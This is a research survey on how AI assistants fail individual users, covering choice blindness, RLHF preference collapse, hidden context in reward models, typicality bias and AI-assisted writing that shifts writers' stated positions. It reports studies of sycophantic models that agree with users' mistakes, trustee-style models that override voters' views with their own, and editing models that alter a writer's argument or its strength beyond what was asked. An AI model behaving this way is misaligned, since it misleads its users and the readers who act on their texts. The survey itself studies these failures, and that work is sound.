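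An assistant would learn a different preference from this student depending on whether it asked him to choose between the two bets or to price them. He surely preferred winning to losing, but he seems to have had no ranking of the two bets that both questions could uncover.

People can also fail to notice when they get something other than what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they reported afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Even when they had unlimited time and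 the faces were dissimilar, they immediately noticed at most 27%.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so the first preference sometimes remained.

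*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied the method to the ratings that developers use to train assistants. Fifty people picked the better response from pairs of AI responses, and the experimenters swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people detected none of their swaps. Some may have noticed without objecting, but a training set would still record the wrong preference. These experiments show that a user's fluent explanation of why she picked a draft is weak evidence that the draft matches what she wanted beforehand. They don't show that the resident would fail to notice if someone reversed her position on the forest, because few people care much about a stranger's photograph or an unfamiliar paragraph.

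Sometimes the user has no prior preference to match, as with the traveller who had not ranked the later trains. *Beyond expert users* (2026) offers a way to describe this in shopping. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the features of a product that could matter, and let $S_t \subseteq \mathcal{F}$ be those on which the shopper has formed a preference by turn $t$ of the conversation. Someone buying her first tent may want to spend under £150 but have no view on how waterproof the floor should be. Recommending a £300 tent would leave a gap between the output and her preferences, but recommending one with a moderately waterproof floor would not, because floor waterproofing is not yet in $S_t$.

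Earlier systems treated users as experts who had preferences about every feature from the start ($S_t = \mathcal{F}$), so asking them many questions was a good strategy. *Beyond expert users* proposes that assistants help people form preferences instead, for example by showing them what a difference between products means in practice. Even when $S_t$ is empty, an output can be judged against the user's broader aims, such as staying dry. A shopper whose tent floor leaks can fairly complain that the tent was a bad choice for her, even if she had no preference about floors. But several floors might serve her aims equally well, and then we can only assess whether the assistant helped her choose or steered her towards one.

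### Keeping old values or following new ones

When someone uses an assistant for years, even her settled values may change, which creates a further difficulty that Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values she began with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she values now. If it holds on too firmly, it will miss real changes, and if it follows too readily, it will help her make excuses.

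Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to help her become that person. The user, a lapsed vegetarian, asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds her that she wants to give up meat, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them but deny it because they have become hard to live by.

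If she says she never cared about vegetarianism, she suggests a misunderstanding, and if she says she no longer cares, she suggests a change. But someone looking for an excuse could say either. Lang draws on Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will, in which a person acts on a way of valuing things that conflicts with the one she endorses after deliberation. The adviser should support the endorsed way of valuing by default, but not unconditionally, because the other may be the beginning of a better one. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong.

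Lang proposes that adviser and user reason together. The adviser asks what has changed and uses its records of her past behaviour to explain any doubts it has, while she draws on what she knows of her own experience. She has to justify her claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one. The adviser waits to revise its models if the evidence is indecisive, and it never forbids her to eat the meat.

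Suppose that after three weeks the man with the phone says he no longer cares about going to bed early, because late evening is the only time he has to himself. That would be a good reason to change his mind, but he would also say it if he wanted an excuse. Lang suggests looking at how he feels. Feeling that he has betrayed himself points to weakness, while feeling that the old aim is now foreign to him points to real change. Choice blindness is a reason for caution, because people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. A better check might be to ask him again at noon after a good night's sleep. If he gives the same answer, the craving for another video is a less likely explanation.

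Reasoning together can also create the values it is supposed to uncover. Lang acknowledges that a user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she does may accept a false account of herself and then change to fit it. Lang proposes that advisers influence people cautiously by default and let them choose how much more influence they want. That reduces the risk, but the man may have no settled view about his bedtime until the assistant starts questioning him.

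The method also favours people who are good at putting their reasons into words, and Lang leaves for future work the case of users who have little self-insight or capacity for long discussion. It also works less well when the adviser controls something. If the assistant has locked the app and won't revise its model until the man justifies himself, it is overruling him. Lang offers a philosophical design without a trial, so we don't know how often such conversations would reach the right answer. They seem more promising for proceeding under uncertainty than for finding out which explanation is true.

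People cannot foresee some changes in themselves, even when they reason well. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and that also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to have one cannot accurately imagine what it would be like for her, and if she has one, she will judge the result with partly different preferences.

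An adviser with data on thousands of similar women might predict that a woman deciding whether to have a child would be glad she did. Paul replies that relying on such predictions alone would mean setting aside the woman's own perspective on one of the most personal decisions of her life. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what life as a mother is like and who she would become. The example is a serious problem for the informed-preference standard because the information she most needs is available only after she chooses, and by then she may be equally glad of whichever choice she made.

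### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar dispute about elected representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, and a trustee votes for what the trustee judges best for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles with four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each.

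They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. The policies included ten contested ones, on matters such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. In the delegate role, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee role, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter, either in the short and long term or over six five-year periods. For the five-year version, Fulay and colleagues added up the scores as

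$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t$$

and recorded a vote for the option with the higher total. With $\alpha$ near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. They also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in mind, and called this its default.

On contested policies, trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term matched the model's default more often than delegate votes did. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Where experts agree, trustee votes were usually closer to the experts' view than delegate votes were, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its trustee votes on some of these issues changed with the wording.

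Delegate and trustee votes diverged most for voters whose expected views were furthest from the default. On contested policies, Republican voters agreed with the default in 19% of delegate votes and 62% of trustee votes, while Democrats' agreement fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning under \$50,000 and from 73% to 78% among those earning over \$100,000.

The models' defaults nearly always matched the experts' views, so a trustee that followed its own default would also have moved towards them. The experiment therefore can't separate good judgement about a voter's interests from the model's own opinion. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their views correctly or whether the trustees served them well. So these results don't establish that models should act as trustees where experts agree and as delegates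 elsewhere.

One of the imaginary voters, Margaret Thompson, is a Republican in poor health who helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored a "yes" vote at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a "no" at 50 and 40, because she could use the money. Its reasoning as trustee did not mention self-reliance. With full information and time to think, Margaret might decide that the pension matters more to her than the principle, or she might still vote "no", knowing what it would cost her. The trustee's scores can't settle which she would choose, because they measure what would make her better off.

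## Why trained models drift from the individual user

A nurse asks an AI assistant to write an email proposing a new rota to her ward manager. She thinks the rota would probably reduce sick leave, but she has doubts. The assistant writes that it will significantly reduce sick leave. This overstates her confidence, and unless the evidence is better than she realises, it also overstates how confident she would be on reflection.

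Nobody intended the assistant's draft to make the nurse sound certain. Her request didn't say how sure she was, the reward model used to train the assistant learned from many raters at once, and raters tend to favour familiar text. Any of these could have produced the draft. Developers also train assistants on what people approve of, which can cause the opposite problem, where the assistant agrees with the nurse when she is wrong.

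### What the request leaves out

The nurse's one-sentence request left many choices open, such as how warm the email should be, whether to mention a colleague who resigned, and whether to ask for a meeting. With no information about her, the assistant can do little better than make the choices that are usual in emails of this kind.

When a model makes the usual choice on every point, each choice can suit most people while the whole draft suits few. Suppose an email requires ten independent choices, and the usual one suits 80% of users each time. All ten then suit only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of users.

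If two people type the same words and the product has stored nothing about either, the assistant draws both drafts from the same set of probabilities, however different their wishes are. Establishing this doesn't require an experiment, but the size of the resulting gaps in everyday use is harder to infer and needs to be measured.

An assistant could ask about a user's preferences before helping, but training doesn't always teach it to ask useful questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) examined a model trained to question users before helping them with a medical reasoning task. The model asked all eight user profiles about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, in the same order, although their preferences were quite different. Error prevention mattered to one of them, an inspector, but the model never asked about the clinical depth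 a doctor wanted or the analogies an artist wanted. It had learned a fixed sequence, so users' answers didn't change what it asked next. This result covers one task and one training method, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

### One reward model for many raters

Training also changes which choices the assistant makes when the user hasn't specified them. Suppose developers show 100 raters a confident version of the nurse's email and a hedged one, and 70 prefer the confident version. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each draft a reward $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers draft $A$ to draft $B$ at

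$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

For this to equal 0.7, the confident draft's reward must be higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

The developers then tune the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse this procedure. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for it.) A setting called $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty. It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ that measured how reliably a person chooses. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of draft $y$ before tuning, the ideal result of tuning is

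$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the two drafts start equally likely, the odds of the confident one become $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ it appears 70% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. At $\beta = 0.5$ it appears about 84% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it appears over 99.9% of the time, so the draft that thirty raters preferred almost never appears.

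With no penalty, a majority of 51 to 49 is enough to make the tuned model produce the majority's choice every time, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. With a penalty, the result also depends on the starting point. If the confident draft starts at a probability of 80% instead of 50%, even $\beta = 1$ raises it to about 90%. These results occur even though the reward model in these calculations represents the raters' choices perfectly.

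They also tested this on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They measured how far each tuned model's probabilities were from those its reward model implied, with zero meaning a perfect match. Standard tuning left distances of 2.23 and 1.16, and changing only the form of the penalty reduced them to 1.57 and 0.68. So the penalty seems to be part of the cause, at least in models of this size.

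If 70% of users want a confident email, 30% want a hedged one, and the assistant can't tell which users are which, always writing the confident version suits 70% of them. Writing hedged emails 30% of the time would represent the raters better as a group, but it would suit only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 58%, of users, because many would get the version meant for somebody else. The nurse's chance of getting a hedged draft would rise from almost none to 30%, but she needs an assistant that can tell she wants one.

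The reward model can't help with that, because its training data doesn't record who preferred what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the data, including the rater's identity. The 70–30 split might come from 100 people who would each choose the confident draft seven times out of ten, or from 70 people who always choose it and 30 who never do. The reward model learns the same difference of 0.85 in both cases.

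Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on many people's pooled preferences ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each output by its average probability of beating the others. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less.

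Suppose reading about the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives twenty units to each of the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

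Pooling raters isn't always harmful. There is a proof that if the hidden differences between raters behave like the same random noise for every output, the reward model will usually rank outputs by their average benefit. The ranking is more likely to go wrong when particular outputs matter a great deal to a few people.

To see whether hidden context shows up in real data, the researchers trained reward models that estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single number. They used data from Anthropic, which had asked raters to judge some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share of the variation in value that the response itself explains ($r^2$) was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they pooled the two without labeling which was which. A second version of the method gave lower figures with the same pattern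 (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

The hidden difference in this experiment was the instruction raters received, not their tastes or values. The experiment is good evidence that pooling can conceal a real conflict, but it doesn't measure how far apart individual raters are. Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which even trained raters had disagreement rates of 37% and 23%, so a 70 to 30 split is plausible.

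### Raters' liking for familiar text

Drafts can come out generic even if raters agree about which ones are good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a "typicality bias", a tendency to favour conventional text whatever its merits. Psychologists have found that people like things more when they have met them before, and that they judge text truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues represent the bias by writing the reward as

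$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does its job, $\pi_0(y)$ is how likely the response was before tuning, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters are giving extra credit for being typical.

To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which raters had scored each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers then used two large models trained only to predict text to calculate how likely each response was. The more likely response tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using the other. Correctness isn't the only legitimate reason to find a response helpful, so some of this may reflect real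 quality, such as clearer writing, though it would be surprising if all of it did.

When developers tune a model on rewards like these, the formula for the tuned probabilities becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, tuning makes responses that were already common more so. For example, the nurse's email could open equally well with a stock phrase or with her kind of dry remark. Suppose that before tuning, the stock phrase has a 60% chance and the dry remark 40%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6, and tuning raises the stock phrase's chance to about 92%. The effect is strongest where many answers are equally good, which is where a person's own taste would otherwise decide.

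Zhang and colleagues measured the bias, but they derived its effect on the tuned model mathematically, from a simplified picture of training. Other evidence fits their conclusion. When they asked models to name a US state, the models repeatedly gave answers like California and Texas. But when they asked for several answers with a probability for each, the results came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly found that when prompts called for every option to come up equally often, models gave the same one more than 94% of the time. The paper traces this to the tuning that teaches models to follow instructions.

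Such narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, outputs can instead be too varied for the task. Further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety, although the paper also states that tuning on people's preferences has tended to reduce variety.

Ressler (2023), in *Automated inauthenticity*, argues that generative AI produces dull work because its basic design "statistically level[s] down" the material it learns from, and connects this with what Kierkegaard, Nietzsche and Heidegger wrote about inauthenticity. The design does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that models' output is more varied before tuning. They also found that asking a tuned model for answers with probabilities brought its variety up to about two-thirds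 of the untuned model's. Much of the levelling therefore seems to come from what raters reward, and a good deal of the variety is still available.

Models also learn raters' other habits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists a preference for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and responses that begin well. It says that problems such as sycophancy are harder to remove than problems with length or formatting, because they come from tendencies in the raters that nobody thought to mention in the instructions.

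### Training on approval

Suppose the nurse also believes that night shifts cause most of the sick leave on her ward, although the records show that they don't. She asks the assistant whether she is right, and it says she is. There is no gap between this answer and her stated belief, but it completely fails to give her what she wanted, which was to know whether that belief was true.

Sycophancy differs from the other failures because the assistant responds closely to the individual user, but to the wrong thing. Most people seem to want the truth, or at least say they do. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI.

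*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) offered an early explanation. As summarised in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the 2023 study found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI attributed the flattery to giving too much weight in training to short-term signs of what users liked.

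Shapira and colleagues worked out that tuning should make a model more sycophantic if its responses that agree with a mistaken user tend to earn higher rewards than its responses that correct the mistake. To find out how often agreement earns more, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

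The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement received the higher reward, and more truthful on the rest. This is fairly direct experimental support for the mechanism. It also shows that training on approval need not produce flattery, since the correction received the higher reward more often than not.

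The reason raters reward agreement is less clear. They may want to be kind to the user, or they may share the user's mistake and think the agreeable answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as when a chatbot's users click a thumbs-up, but this is still conjecture.

Several experiments have since looked at how sycophancy affects users and whether they like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

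Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the system again. In two further experiments, with 1,605 people and imaginary conflicts, the effects on judgement were larger. Making the AI's tone warmer or more machine-like didn't change these effects, and neither did telling people a human had written the reply.

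Since the comparison was with an AI that disapproved, some of the difference may come from disapproval making people think worse of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This might mean that the disapproving AI caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments. But Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which would make a neutral AI a poor comparison. The two experiments also addressed different questions, so their results don't strictly conflict.

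Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, people who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to find it the easiest to talk to and to feel that it understood them best. People who picked the challenging AI more often credited it with the most objective advice. People may therefore know roughly what they are getting, and some of them want company more than they want to be corrected.

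Warning people that an AI is sycophantic may not protect them either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the AI but not its effect on them.

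Naveed and Fain tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, both in its default form and with instructions to be objective or sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the objective version was still right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. All the versions did about equally well on ordinary questions without this pressure. In discussions of policy with 200 people, the objective version scored lowest for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default for trust. The researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it. Tone probably doesn't fully explain these reactions, because Ibrahim and colleagues had given all their versions the same instructions about tone, and most people still chose the sycophantic one.

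The default version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic versions. A developer relying on these ratings would have had reason not to make the assistant more objective, but no reason to make it more sycophantic.

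## Text written in the user's name

The ward manager who receives the nurse's email can't see how sure the nurse is, so she will probably conclude from its confident wording that the nurse is confident. Several groups of researchers have found that AI changes both what such texts argue and what readers conclude about their senders, but they seem to disagree about whether it makes people's positions look stronger or more neutral.

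### What readers conclude about the writer

Röttger and colleagues ran five studies in the UK, starting with the experiment in which 1,501 people edited AI paragraphs until the text reflected their opinion. Each writer got three political propositions from a pool of 100, split equally between left-leaning and right-leaning. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own version based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, which were among the leading assistants when the study began in June 2025.

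Writers changed the AI paragraph 23% of the time, usually only slightly. The researchers then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI, and asked them about 29 things, from how clear the paragraph was to how angry or well paid the writer seemed. When they compared the two versions, they left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably have sent that one.

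The AI versions gave a different impression on all 29. On a 100-point scale, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed slightly less angry. The odds that readers would place them in a higher education bracket were about five times as high, and the odds that readers would take them for native English speakers were about four times as high.

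Giving the model more input from the writer reduced these distortions but did not remove them. Across the 20 questions that readers answered on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating and 10.2 when it had her bullet points. It fell to 6.0 when the model was given her full paragraph and told to improve it, and to 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. The three models had similar averages, between 8.6 and 8.8, as one would expect if similar training had given them similar tendencies.

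Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with how the writers had described themselves, for example how confident they were, and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that AI did more than improve the writing. Clearer writing alone might have made the impressions more accurate, since a muddled paragraph can also misrepresent its writer.

Apparent confidence also rose more for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem less sure. It rose 18.3 points for those at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence and 2.6 points for those at the 90th. The nurse, who has doubts about her rota, is therefore likely to be misread more than a colleague without doubts.

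Writers welcomed some of these effects. When asked how acceptable each kind of change would be, they rated seeming clearer at 80.8 out of 100 on average, but seeming more extreme at only 35.0. Yet many had just approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. It is unclear whether they knew they were approving this change, and whether their approval should outweigh their objection.

### Warnings, instructions and reranking

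In the second study, 669 new writers did the same task, and most of them saw a pop-up message before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One group read a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. A second group read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third read about all of these effects. None of the messages detectably changed how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it.

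Röttger and colleagues conclude that writers probably don't accept these distortions out of ignorance that they can occur. That seems right, but the messages described what AI tends to do, not what it had done to the paragraph on the screen. A writer could believe the warning and still see nothing extreme in her own text.

The third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried to fix the problem in the model instead. It used only bullet points as input, because AI had added the most extremity to those. Without any intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word addition to the model's instructions explained the problem and asked it to preserve the writer's position. This reduced the effect to 6.2 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

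A method called reranking worked better. The model wrote several candidate paragraphs, and software chose the one that seemed closest to the writer in strength of opinion. To do this, the researchers trained two reward models on readers' ratings from the first study. One predicts where readers would place an AI paragraph $y_k$ on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it). The other looks at the writer's bullet points $b$ and predicts where readers would place the paragraph she would write herself. The difference in extremity is

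$$\delta_k = |f_{\text{para}}(y_k) - 50| - |f_{\text{bullet}}(b) - 50|$$

Suppose the second model predicts 65 for the writer's own paragraph, which is 15 points from the middle. A candidate at 80 is 30 points from the middle, so $\delta_k = 15$, and a candidate at 60 has $\delta_k = -5$. The software picks the candidate with the smallest difference, but counts overstatement about one and a half times as heavily as understatement, because more writers had objected to it. (A candidate at 35 would have a perfect score of zero despite taking the opposite side. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, since the model has the writer's reasons in front of it.)

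Reranking cut the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also reduced how often writers strictly preferred the AI text to their own, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. This is probably because readers who find a paragraph more extreme also tend to find it more confident and clearer, so choosing milder paragraphs gave up some of what writers liked. The boosts to apparent confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%.

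This suggests that developers may not solve the problem unprompted, because a company that counts how often users accept its drafts would see reranking as a step backwards. Clarity and restraint may still be compatible. The software chose among a handful of candidates by extremity alone, and a method that also rewarded clarity might reduce acceptance less.

### Trust and persuasion

A distortion matters more if readers act on it. In the fourth study, 802 readers each received 20p per round and chose how much to give to a paragraph's writer. They understood that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more showed trust. Readers gave 1.56p more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to writers of unassisted ones. In the fifth study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted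 paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did.

The gains in trust and persuasion were largest where the AI version differed most from the writer's own. In those pairs, the AI version gained 2.49p more trust and moved readers 2.87 points further. Where the two versions gave similar impressions, the AI version gained 0.58p more trust and was not detectably more persuasive. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance as such.

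Another explanation is that the human paragraphs in the high-distortion group were easier to beat. The researchers picked the pairs that readers had already rated most and least differently, rather than creating more and less distorted versions of the same paragraph. AI had changed the weakest human paragraphs most, so the high-distortion group probably contained many of them. On either explanation, readers trusted people more because of qualities those people had not shown in their own writing. If the ward manager agrees to the rota because the email sounds so sure, and sick leave hasn't fallen in six months, the nurse will have to explain why.

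All five studies used British participants and political opinions, and the writers had little to gain or lose from the result. People may check a job application more carefully than a paragraph written for a researcher.

### Essays that take no side

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* presents contrary evidence on strength of opinion. In its first experiment, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly, for instance to look things up, or refused to let it write anything. The other 27 relied on it heavily to write the text.

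Another AI model then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. For example, if 30 in every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 in every 100 would be neutral with heavy use.

The researchers randomised access to the AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it, which weakens the case that AI caused the neutrality. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might be more willing to let a machine write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the headline figure leaves out the light users. Their essays resembled the unassisted ones, which fits both explanations. The neutrality finding also comes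 from comparing groups of people rather than comparing each essay with what its writer thought beforehand, so it doesn't show how many of the neutral essays misrepresented their writers.

The paper's second experiment used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. They could then compare each model's changes with the student's own, and the comparison didn't depend on who chose to use AI.

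The researchers compared the revisions using software that represents a text's meaning as a set of numbers. The students had made small changes in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and produced versions unlike anything the students had written. The models also replaced more words. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their vocabularies diverge. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, Claude Haiku, which made the smallest changes of the models, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

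Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. Much of what such edits remove is "I" and "my", along with the experiences the student was using as evidence.

Asking only for grammar corrections did not always prevent changes to the argument. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently, which turned the student's doubt about whether to have the cars into a question of how to introduce them.

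The experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to correct only grammar was also given advice to change the content, which might explain some of the rewriting. However, the paper reports that the comments helped limit the models' changes, and that the essays' emotional tone changed even more without them.

The same paper examines reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers have more at stake than students in an experiment because senior colleagues can see their names and the rules forbid AI-written reviews. Detection software still classed 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. Among about 9,000 papers with one human and one AI review, the human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. Differences between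 the papers can't explain this, since both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who hand their reviews to AI may already care about different things.

### Which way the text moves

A model can make people's texts stronger or weaker without favouring one side of an argument overall. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also favour particular sides. They gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

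Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the shift is the AI version's score minus the original's. With few exceptions, each model consistently shifted posts on a given topic in one direction, and that direction was mostly the same for models from different companies. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that the models shifted posts towards, and atheism and the death penalty among those that they shifted posts away from.

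A model's own opinions may influence its edits and so explain the shifts. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model directly for a statement on every topic. The opinions in these statements were moderately correlated with the shifts ($r = 0.41$), but on atheism the models expressed support in their statements while editing posts to be less favourable. A model's stated opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to how it will edit a post.

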